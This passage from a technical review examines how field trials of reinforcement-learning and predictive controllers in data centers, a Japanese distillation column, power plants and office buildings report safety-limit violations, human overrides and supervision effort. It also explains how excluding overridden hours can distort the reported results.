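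The article calls the system safe and dependable but doesn't report how many violations, automatic handovers or operator exits occurred, or how many commands the local system rejected. Google presumably had these figures in its logs. The number of automatic handovers would be especially informative, because violating a safety limit triggers one.

### Two server rooms in China

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed claim about violations. Offline RL learns from existing records without trying actions on the real equipment. The agent controlled air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data center that hosts a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, it directly set the units' fan speeds and valve positions. The cold aisles had to stay at or below 25 °C.

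This limit enters the reward as a penalty proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − 25)), where T is the cold-aisle temperature in °C. This expression equals 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. Because the penalty starts to rise below the limit, the agent has a reason to keep some distance from it. The squared penalty in the Swiss office, by contrast, was zero until a violation occurred. Zhan and colleagues still acknowledge that penalties may not ensure safety in some conditions and suggest a method with explicit constraints for future work.

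The agent learned from 20 months of records in one room and 15 in the other. As elsewhere, the records covered only a narrow range of commands, so training penalized commands that differed from the recorded ones. Training also used two models, one predicting forward in time and the other backward, and penalized commands for which they disagreed, because the predictions were then less trustworthy.

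The data center's operator let the agent control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. Until then, the original PID controllers ran the remaining units. This was a sensible precaution because those units could compensate for some of the agent's mistakes, but for the same reason the early tests are weaker evidence about the agent.

| Room and units under RL control | Test length | Reduction in cooling energy per unit of server energy |
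|---|---|---|
| Room A, 4 of 11 | Three days, 6.5 to 7.5 hours each | 15 to 18% |
| Room A, 6 of 11 | 6 days | 16% |
| Room A, all 11 | 24 hours | 21% |
| Room B, 4 of 10 | Three days, 6.5 to 7.5 hours each | 14% |
| Room B, 6 of 10 | 6 days | 16% |
| Room B, all 10 | 55 hours | 20% |

The percentages include the electricity used by the air-cooling units, about 25 to 37 kW per room, but not by the chillers and pumps that supply them. The water temperature and pump speed changed little after the agent took over all the units, so the agent probably didn't just shift the work to the chillers. The PID results in this comparison come from two days in May, whereas the tests with all units took place in October and November.

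In a separate test, the agent ran four units in Room B for 14 days, and PID ran them for the next 14. The cold aisles stayed below 25 °C under both controllers. In total, the agent operated for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, and the researchers report no violations of safety or operating limits.

If violations occurred at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with one every 28 days. The 79 hours of full control in the table would rule out only rates above about one a day. This calculation ignores how far the temperature was from its limit. Zhan and colleagues report that the temperature stayed well below 25 °C and plot its distribution for the 14-day test, which is more reassuring than a count of zero. Because of this margin, however, the trial provides little evidence about how the agent behaves near the limit.

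The agent might have been slow to respond to a cooling emergency because the software smoothed its commands by averaging each one with the previous four. If the agent had suddenly requested full cooling, the units would have received a fifth of the change immediately and all of it only after 20 minutes. These figures are calculated from the published settings, and no such emergency occurred. The paper's account of the system does not mention an automatic fallback to PID.

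Violations were unacceptable in the data center, so the researchers compared algorithms in a small room with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Each controller ran for six hours at each of three server loads. Two other learning methods saved energy but broke the limit, while the researchers' own agent always stayed within it and was the most energy-efficient at every load. Training on existing records is therefore not enough by itself to keep an agent within its limits. The agent's task was easier here because it only adjusted the air conditioner's temperature setpoint, while the machine's own controls ran the fan and compressor.

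The researchers also tried temperature penalties five and ten times as large. The agent stayed within the limit each time, and its energy use showed no consistent trend. They take this to mean the reward needs little tuning. Another explanation is that the limit was easy to meet in these tests, so the size of the penalty hardly mattered.

### Data-center deployments in 2026

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that deployment evidence has lagged behind the algorithms. No 2026 paper by a data-center operator appears to report data on temperature excursions under a learning controller.

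Researchers still commonly use simulation to train and test RL controllers for data centers. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) tests RL agents on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real data center, with limits of 18 to 27 °C and 30 to 60% relative humidity at the server inlets. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training in a simulator, to avoid overheating and breaches of service requirements.

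In June 2026, the vendor FLUIX AI (2026) announced that its system had directly controlled cooling for several months at TenHats, a data center in Knoxville, Tennessee. It claimed "zero SLA excursions", meaning that conditions stayed within the limits of the service-level agreement with customers. The claim is less impressive if those limits are loose. For example, if the agreement allows 27 °C and the room normally runs at 22 °C, a rise to 26 °C would not count as an excursion. The announced energy saving of 0.4 MWh a day was modeled.

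Another vendor, Phaidra, addresses sudden changes in server load, which Google's MPC controller assumed would not occur within its planning horizon. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* describes an RL agent that uses the power drawn by each rack to adjust the coolant before its temperature rises. The company claims this reduces the response delay from minutes to under 10 seconds in production. A faster response should prevent some violations, but the delay alone doesn't show how many remain.

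### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-known RL deployment in a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column must stay near a target level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. The column uses a varying supply of waste heat from other processes, and steam makes up the rest.

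PID and other conventional controllers had failed to balance these aims, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. An RL algorithm from the control company Yokogawa took over these valves. According to Yokogawa (2022), it moved them directly, without a PID loop in between.

The plant introduced the algorithm in stages. It first learned on a simulator, in about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then checked it against past and live data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand, as an ENEOS manager explains in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. This tested the agent more thoroughly than shadow mode would have, because the column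 responded to the recommendations that operators accepted. They could still reject a bad one before it did any harm.

When the agent gained direct control, fixed rules limited its commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown system stayed active. Operators could switch the agent off and return to normal control. These safeguards are much better than relying on the reward to keep the plant safe, and they are probably the part of the project that is easiest to apply elsewhere.

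The agent ran the column for 35 days from January 17, 2022, until a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that no product fell outside its quality limits. Yokogawa's original announcement is slightly less definite, stating that "basically, no human intervention was required". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant staff member recalls that operators called several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected.

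After about a year, ENEOS formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that, compared with manual control, the system cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40%, not the whole plant's consumption, and stated that "no problems were observed". By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years, and the ENEOS manager reported no problems related to the model.

The claim about off-spec product is the most useful of these. Product quality is a commercial requirement, and a plant has good reason to check it before shipping. But the column had already made good product most of the time, with occasional brief upsets, according to the Chemical Processing article. If such upsets had occurred at random about once a month, there would have been a 31% chance of none in 35 days even without the new controller. (The monthly rate is invented, since the article doesn't give one.)

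Less has been published about the liquid level. Plant staff describe a range of ±5% around the target and hope to reduce it to ±2%. No published account reports how often or how far the level left the ±5% range, or how many alarms and interlock trips occurred. The level could have left the range many times without spoiling the product.

The accounts also differ on whether the controller changed. One advantage listed in the 2023 announcement is that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during maintenance. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022 after the shutdown. The update may have been minor, but if the model changed substantially, the 35-day test is weak evidence about the version that ran afterwards.

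### Advice to power-plant operators

A coal-fired boiler has more limits than the column. The pressure inside must stay slightly negative, and the steam must have the right temperature and pressure while the plant meets electricity demand. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an offline RL system for such boilers and reports its deployment at four power stations in China. Its lead researcher also led the data-center study.

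DeepThermal used readings from more than 700 sensors to recommend settings for valves, fans and other equipment, but operators in the control room made the changes. The screen marked settings in red or yellow when they were far from the recommended values. The paper doesn't report how often operators followed the advice or which recommendations they rejected.

The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. The researchers added violations of the load, pressure and temperature limits into a separate cost, using weights that experts chose, and a Lagrangian method kept the average cost below an allowance. If the allowance is 10 and two limits have equal weight, a policy can use all 10 on violations of the furnace pressure limit. The weights make some violations count more than others, but they don't guarantee that the policy will put the most important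 limit first.

The agent trained on one to two years of records and on a simulator learned from them. To avoid relying on bad simulations, the software added small random errors to the simulator's inputs and discarded results that changed a lot. It also reduced the reward for simulated situations that were rare in the records. These precautions should make strange recommendations less likely, but they don't check a recommendation before the operator sees it.

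The published field tests lasted one to two hours. At the Langfang power station, efficiency rose by up to 0.65 percentage points, from 93.34% to 93.99%. A gain of half a percentage point can save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. However, the reported gains are differences between the highest efficiency during each test and the efficiency at its start. Because efficiency fluctuates anyway, this method would usually show some improvement even if the advice had no effect. Comparing average efficiency with and without the advice would be more convincing.

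The paper states that the system ensured safe operation and passed acceptance checks by industry experts. It reports that nitrogen oxides stayed fairly stable or fell, but it gives no violation figures for load, furnace pressure or steam temperature. The only quantitative test of the constraint method used a simulated running robot with a limit on the force in its joints. Operators at the power stations could ignore dangerous advice, so even a record with no violations would reflect their judgment as well as the agent's.

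### What a report of no violations can support

| System | Role | Published information on violations | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | Direct control | Share of data close to targets | Readings above the upper limits |
| Gamble and Gao | Direct control | Description of safeguards | Violations and automatic handovers |
| Zhan and colleagues, data center | Direct control | None above 25 °C in 2,000 hours, with some temperatures plotted | Full log, behavior near the limit |
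| FLUIX AI | Direct control | No excursions beyond the service agreement | Measured temperatures |
| Yokogawa, distillation column | Direct control after six months of advice | No off-spec product in 35 days | Level excursions, alarms, interlock trips |
| DeepThermal | Advice | General statement that operation was safe | Pressure, load and temperature violations |

In the DeepThermal paper, "no violation reported" means only that the researchers published no figures on violations. The data-center study makes the stronger claim that its researchers looked for violations of a stated limit and found none. To show that none occurred, they would need to publish a complete log from sensors covering every rack, with readings frequent enough to catch short excursions.

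Company announcements are good evidence that a system exists and roughly how it works. The Yokkaichi plant also kept using its controller for four years, which would be unlikely if the controller regularly spoiled the product or tripped the plant's interlocks. But this is evidence only against frequent and costly violations. Companies also choose which projects to announce, and they have little reason to publicize a test that ended in an emergency shutdown.

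Several announcements of the same project are not independent confirmation. Yokogawa published three of the accounts of the distillation column, one of its vice presidents wrote the Chemical Processing article, and it sponsored the Control Global coverage. Technical papers can have similar ties. Google's employees tested Google's own controller, and employees of a company that helped fund the 2025 data-center study also co-wrote it. But technical papers usually contain claims specific enough to check. A company could provide the same in a press release by adding the limits, the number of interlock trips and the worst excursion.

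Even complete operating records would be weak evidence about serious accidents. If these accidents occurred at random, four years without one would rule out only rates above about one every 16 months, and even much lower rates would be unacceptable at any chemical plant. Evidence that a plant is safe enough has to come mainly from tests of its interlocks and shutdown systems, which engineers can run without waiting for the controller to fail.

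## When operators and occupants take control back

Interlocks and automatic fallback respond only to conditions that an engineer anticipated, but people can respond to anything they notice. They may smell smoke, know that someone is working in a room the schedule lists as empty, or dislike what the controller is doing. Some overrides prevent harm and others disrupt a good plan, but both kinds change the meaning of a trial's savings and violation figures.

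### Five ways to override a controller

Occupants mostly override a controller by changing a thermostat. Building operators can replace a setpoint, narrow the range the controller may choose from, switch the controller off, or refuse to switch it on again. The effects in the table are inferred from how controllers and savings calculations work, because field trials have hardly measured them.

| Override | Controller's data | Reported savings | Reported violations |
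|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant changes a thermostat | The room follows a command the controller did not send | Rise or fall with the new setpoint | Depend on whether the limit moves with the setpoint |
| Operator replaces a setpoint | The same, but for a whole system | Usually fall | Usually fall, if the new setpoint is cautious |
| Operator narrows the permitted range | Little variation to learn from | Shrink, although the controller counts as running | Move toward the baseline's |
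| Operator switches the controller off | A gap, often in difficult conditions | Look higher if the analyst drops the gap | Look lower if the analyst drops the gap |
| Operator refuses to switch it on again | No further data | Cover only the time before the refusal | Cover only the time before the refusal |

How a thermostat change affects the violation figures depends on how researchers define the limit. *Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control* (Blum, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which describes the first tests in the Berkeley office, measures discomfort in rooms with thermostats as how far the temperature was outside the room's own heating and cooling setpoints. If such a room is at 25 °C with a cooling setpoint of 24 °C, the violation is 1 K. If an occupant who feels too warm lowers the setpoint to 22 °C, the violation becomes 3 K although the room is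 no warmer. If an operator raises the setpoint to 26 °C, the violation disappears. A fixed limit avoids both effects but ignores what the occupant wants, so it would be best to report violations of both the fixed limit and the setpoints.

The optimizer and the occupant may also be adjusting the same setting. *BuildingIQ Technology Field Validation* describes a commercial optimizer, tested at five sites, that writes temperature setpoints directly to the units serving individual rooms where it can. Elsewhere it changes the temperature and pressure of the air leaving the central air handler. An occupant's thermostat change can replace the optimizer's setpoint at a room unit. It can't replace a central setting, so the room's controls and the optimizer may work against each other for hours. (This is an inference from the design.)

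An unrecorded override is as misleading to a learning agent as the lost messages in the Indiana house. But an override also contains information about comfort. In two earlier field studies that Blum and colleagues reviewed, occupants sent comfort feedback to the MPC controller. One study used it to adjust the permitted temperature range, and the other to correct the predicted mean vote. Such feedback lets occupants object without canceling the controller's whole plan.

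### Controllers that are on but can barely act

Narrowing a controller's limits is the easiest override to miss, because the software still lists the controller as running. Blum and colleagues' trial shows how much these limits could matter. On a warm October day, the existing controls ran one rooftop unit's fan at about 80% of its design airflow. On a similar day, MPC supplied colder air and needed only about half the design airflow until the afternoon. In their model, fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so the lower airflow reduces fan power by 76%.

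Half the design airflow was also the lowest that MPC could choose, a limit that kept the cooling coil from freezing. If a nervous operator had raised this minimum to 70%, the greatest possible reduction in fan power would have been 33%. At 80% it would have been zero, with MPC on the whole time. (The two higher minimums are invented.)

*Field evaluation of performance of HVAC optimization system in commercial buildings* reports that a commercial predictive optimizer saved between 0 and 9% of HVAC energy in four buildings. Blum and colleagues list the buildings as an office, a courthouse, a hospital and a high school, tested for 7 to 15 months. The evaluation found that the optimizer works best when equipment is in good condition and can use the full range of optimized setpoints. Narrow setpoint limits may explain some of the poor results, but faulty equipment or a baseline that was already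 good may also explain them, and the abstract doesn't separate these causes.

Some narrow limits reflect legitimate local knowledge. Hospitals need strict control of air pressure between spaces, which Blum and colleagues give as a reason MPC may not reach its full savings. In the Berkeley office, staff had reasons for their settings that an energy model would not reveal. They had capped many underfloor fans at about half speed to keep the noise down, and they kept the rooftop units running around the clock, partly because the office floors contained rooms of critical computer equipment.

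The standard measure of how much a plant uses its MPC is the service factor, the share of time the controller is on. A controller that runs for 684 of the 720 hours in a month has a service factor of 95%. But operators can usually set an upper and a lower limit for every valve or setpoint the controller moves, and by bringing the two limits together they can hold a variable in place without switching the controller off. If they do this to eight of ten variables for half the time, the controller can move only six on average, and a fairer figure would be 95% × 0.6, or 57%.

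An operator might hold a valve in place because it sticks, a technician is repairing a sensor, the model no longer matches the plant after a modification, or the operator mistrusts the controller. Restricting a sticking valve is good practice if somebody restores its range after the repair. Logging each limit change with a reason and an expiry date would help distinguish sensible restrictions from forgotten ones.

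None of the industrial deployments described earlier has a published service factor. Operators reportedly never took over during the 35-day test at the Yokkaichi distillation column, which implies a service factor of 100%. That figure would not reflect the effect of the fixed rules that limited the agent's commands, and no account reports how wide those limits were or whether anyone changed them.

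In the Berkeley office, MPC ran on roughly 73% of the planned days (41 of 56), if each of the four runs in 2023–24 was meant to last two weeks. The dates given by Zanetti and colleagues show that the runs lasted 6, 10, 16 and 11 days. The cause of each early end is not documented, so the lost days may reflect technical failures as well as human decisions.

### Looking for an override rate

An override rate could be the number of overrides per day of operation or the share of hours affected. To interpret it, readers need to know how many people could intervene, because one thermostat change a day might be alarming in a single office but excellent in a tower. They also need to know what prompted the overrides and how often people intervened under the baseline controller.

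| Trial | Time under MPC | Comparison | Published information on intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss office, fully occupied | 7 months | Simulated standard control | Control was reliable, with good comfort |
| Berkeley office, 2020 | 31 days | 27 days of baseline, roughly alternating weeks | Operators had off switches; researchers changed one limit by hand |
| Berkeley office, 2023–25 | 73 days | Baseline at other times | Staff closed dampers; no complaints in July 2025 |
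| Four US commercial buildings | 7 to 15 months | Energy use before installation | Comfort neither improved nor worsened |
| Four California projects, including the Berkeley office | Not stated | Baseline operation | Researchers had to monitor the controllers constantly |

*Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building* (2016) describes the Swiss trial, which took place in the Allschwil office. Pritoni and colleagues describe the California projects. The Berkeley papers, the California overview and the abstracts of the Swiss and four-building studies give neither an override rate nor the number of people who could have intervened.

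This is not evidence that people left the controllers alone. In the 2020 Berkeley trial, an operator could switch off MPC for the whole system or for any one of the four rooftop units. The software sent emails and text messages whenever MPC went on or off, stating when and how, so the researchers probably had most of the data they needed to count shutdowns. They might not have had a count of thermostat changes, because that would require searching the building management system's records separately.

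The number of people who could complain also matters. Blum and colleagues ran their trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the building had far fewer occupants than usual. *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-day test of an RL agent and a 22-day test of a rule-based controller in a mock office with six cubicles, where heated mannequins took the place of workers. The experiment could show whether the agent kept the room within its limits, but no occupant was there to override it.

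*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* records three discomfort reports from the occupied Indiana house. These don't show how often occupants overrode the controller, since someone could complain without touching the thermostat or change it without complaining. *Practical challenges of model predictive control (MPC)*, which covers small and medium commercial buildings in California, treats interaction with end users as one of the main practical problems, but its summary gives no figures.

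### How quickly people change a thermostat

*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) models how long people took to override a setpoint change, using five-minute data donated by owners of ecobee thermostats. These were ordinary connected thermostats without MPC or RL control. On average, an override of 2 °F (1.1 K) came after about 30 minutes, and one of 8 °F (4.4 K) after about 15 minutes.

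Kane and Sharma conclude that the degree of discomfort strongly affects how fast people react. That is plausible, but the size of a thermostat change is an imperfect measure of discomfort, because some people turn a thermostat far down thinking the room will cool faster.

These figures measure how quickly people override setpoint changes, not how often. The average could be 30 minutes whether people override half of the changes or one in a hundred. The speed matters for a controller that plans in one-hour steps, as both controllers in the Indiana house did, because an occupant could easily reject a setpoint before the controller's next decision. An hourly log might then record only an average of the two settings.

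Demand-response programs, in which a utility adjusts customers' thermostats when electricity is scarce, would be a closer comparison because the utility, like an optimizer, changes the setpoint for reasons the occupant may not share. A program's opt-out rate would still not transfer directly to an office, because office workers did not volunteer for the experiment and do not receive a lower bill.

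*CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulation environment for groups of buildings, shows how researchers can use thermostat records to include overrides in simulations. They group occupants by preferred temperature, then estimate how likely each group is to raise or lower the setpoint, and by how much. They use separate models for summer, winter and the seasons between. This is more realistic than assuming that occupants never override the controller. But people who override a familiar schedule may behave differently when an optimizer starts heating at 4 am for reasons they can't see.

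### Deleting the difficult hours

In this invented example, a new controller runs an office for 200 occupied hours, and the baseline runs it for another 200 in similar weather. On the hottest afternoons, the operator loses patience with the new controller and takes over for a total of 20 hours. The rooms are too warm for 12 of those hours, some of them because the controller had not cooled the building enough that morning.

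| Hours included | Violations, new controller | Violations, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All hours | 20 of 200 (10%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Overridden hours removed | 8 of 180 (4.4%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Equally hot hours removed from both | 8 of 180 (4.4%) | 6 of 180 (3.3%) |

The new controller had more violations than the baseline. Removing the overridden hours makes its violation rate appear to be about half the baseline's, but if the analyst also removes the 20 hottest hours from the baseline, the new controller again has more violations.

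Excluding overridden hours can distort savings in the same way. Suppose the baseline would use 10 kWh in each of the 180 ordinary hours and 30 kWh in each of the 20 hot ones. The new controller saves 20% in the ordinary hours, or 360 kWh. In the hot hours, the operator overrides it, cools hard and uses 10% more than the baseline would, or 60 kWh. The saving is 20% without the overridden hours and 12.5% with them.

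An analyst can cause this without intending to hide anything. The Indiana researchers removed days with less than 20 hours of operation by one controller, which was a reasonable response to technical interruptions. But in a building with an active operator, the same rule would remove every day the operator switched the controller off for an afternoon.

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug. They commonly compare everyone assigned to the drug, including those who stopped, with everyone assigned to the alternative. A building study can likewise count every hour toward the controller that was scheduled to run, even when someone overrode it. This measures what an owner would get from the controller and its operators together. A second figure, for only the hours when the controller was in charge, can help engineers improve it.

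A refusal before the trial has a similar effect, but leaves no hours of data to delete. *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* describes experiments at 14 buildings in Michigan and four in North Carolina. Some managers and occupants did not want anyone to change how their HVAC equipment ran, so the researchers excluded sensitive spaces. The results therefore don't cover the rooms where a violation might have mattered most.

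### When people are right, wrong, late or absent

A human override is safer if the controller receives it as a new limit. The best-documented case for human intervention is the wildfire near the Berkeley office. Staff were right to close the dampers against the smoke, but MPC malfunctioned until the researchers wrote a wildfire mode, which only set the minimum and maximum outdoor airflow to zero.

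Other interventions turn out to be unnecessary. In the 2020 trial, an alarm repeatedly disabled one rooftop unit's compressors for up to a few hours. The first time this happened under MPC, the researchers set the unit's cooling limit to zero by hand and restored it afterwards. Later they left the limit alone, because the alarms were short and this unit had little cooling to do.

Operators also have an incentive to intervene too readily. Gunay (2016) observes that they tend to choose conservative setpoints and schedules, which keep most occupants comfortable and complaints rare but take little account of energy use. This is understandable if operators get the complaints about hot rooms and someone else pays the energy bill. At the California campus in Pritoni and colleagues' overview, operators running the plant by hand kept the chillers going and used the chilled-water tank cautiously. MPC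 drew on the tank much more heavily and reduced the chilled-water load by about 80% between 5 and 9 pm. Holding cold water in reserve is expensive, but it protects against a chiller failure, and a few successful evenings don't show how much that protection is worth.

Occupants can make the same kind of mistake. Kane and Sharma describe distrust of automation as a cause of overrides, and these overrides may satisfy neither the occupants nor the building's other aims. For example, someone who feels cool at 4:30 pm might cancel the pre-cooling that would have kept the house comfortable through the evening, when electricity is expensive.

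Interventions can also come late. The Berkeley researchers knew about the failed compressors before MPC took over on March 12, 2025, but on March 24 it was still planning with the old cooling limits. They may have kept those limits deliberately to compare them with the new ones, since they published the results for March 24 and 25 side by side. If not, 12 days would be a long time for a controller to rely on broken equipment.

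An off switch protects a building only if someone notices when to use it, and sometimes nobody is watching or nobody can intervene. The inner areas of the Berkeley office had no thermostats, so people sitting there could not adjust the temperature as their colleagues near the windows could. The building management system did not measure the temperature there until the researchers installed 16 sensors. In the July 2025 test, the researchers left MPC unattended most of the time. No occupant complained, so it may well have needed no correction.

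Operators can also take control back by learning from the optimizer. Before the 2020 trial, the Berkeley office's fans ran at nearly constant speed all year. Afterwards, the facilities team used what MPC had done to write new rules with occupancy schedules and adjustable air pressure. According to *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, the rules achieved much of the energy saving with far less complexity. MPC still used 45% less energy than this improved baseline in 2023–24, when it could also choose when to run the equipment outside working hours. Even so, rules that the staff understand and can repair may be the better choice for many buildings.

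### Who watches the controller

Supervision takes time from people with scarce skills. Highly trained researchers often have to watch a predictive controller continuously to keep it from failing, which Pritoni and colleagues call the "PhD-in-the-loop" problem. In their projects, designing the controller took weeks to months, tuning it on site took weeks, and handing it over and training the staff took days to weeks more. The work required knowledge of mechanical systems, building science, data and optimization.

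Zanetti and colleagues give the most detailed labor figures. The last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Berkeley project | Days under MPC | Total person-days | Testing, deployment and coordination | The same, per day under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 239 | 60 | 1.9 |
| 2023–24 | 46 | 88 | 48 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 27 | 27 | 10 | 0.4 |

The three projects took 354 person-days in total. (The paper's conclusion gives 327, which matches the total for the first two alone.) Most of the work was development that a company could partly reuse in its next building. The figures don't list the hours spent watching the controller separately, but Zanetti and colleagues report that live monitoring took considerable effort at first and less as the software became more reliable. The low figure for 2025 includes the July test, so some of the labor was saved by skipping supervision.

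Giving people fewer decisions to review can reduce the burden. QCoefficient, a company that optimizes large commercial buildings, typically sends one set of temperature setpoints a day, which an operator screens before the building uses it. The company told a 2023 workshop that this simplifies cybersecurity and builds trust. The Berkeley controller made a new plan every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, too often for an operator to review each one. But a daily plan can't adapt to surprises such as those at the California campus, where passing clouds could reduce solar power by two megawatts in under 15 minutes.

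Another approach is to introduce the controller slowly. San Diego Gas & Electric's *Predictive Model-Based HVAC Control Enhancement Software* (2015) describes a commercial product that first learned how the building behaved and then gradually took control, over four to six weeks. This gives staff time to object before the controller has full authority. A savings or violation figure for those weeks would partly reflect the old controls, so it needs a separate label.

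In *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, workshop participants warn that a few occupant complaints or one frustrated operator can end a project, however much it saves. Operators have often heard earlier vendors promise to "optimize" their building and fail to deliver. Pritoni and colleagues add that many operators are new to advanced controllers and worry that automatic changes could cause widespread mechanical failures. Projects that end this way may never be published, in which case the published trials would overstate how acceptable the technology is to operators.

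Cost is also an obstacle. The Swiss office trial concluded that the initial investment was probably too high to justify from operating savings alone, at least for similar buildings and with the tools of the time. QCoefficient typically pays about $60,000 for access to a large building's management system, and estimates that providing that access costs the system's provider about $10,000 in labor. The US Department of Energy's *BuildingIQ Inc*, a summary of a project the department funded, states that the software reduces the need for staff to intervene to achieve savings, but lists as a market barrier that the product changes the practices and skills building operators need.

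Responsibility for failures is also often unclear. Companies that monitor buildings usually report faults and leave the owner's staff to operate the equipment. A company that runs MPC changes the equipment's settings and so takes on operating risk, and Zanetti and colleagues see no clear business or liability model for this. If operators or vendors expect to be blamed for a failure, they have good reason to be cautious, operators by switching the controller off early and vendors by accepting very narrow limits.

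Zanetti and colleagues suggest that AI agents could take over some of the expert work. One would map a building's data, others would build and test the controller, and another would monitor it and decide which problems to pass to a person. They warn that a language model could produce a plausible but wrong setpoint that damages equipment before anyone intervenes. The supervising agent could also make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents it checks, especially in unusual situations. In those situations, a building most needs a person who knows it well, but that person would have had less practice running it.
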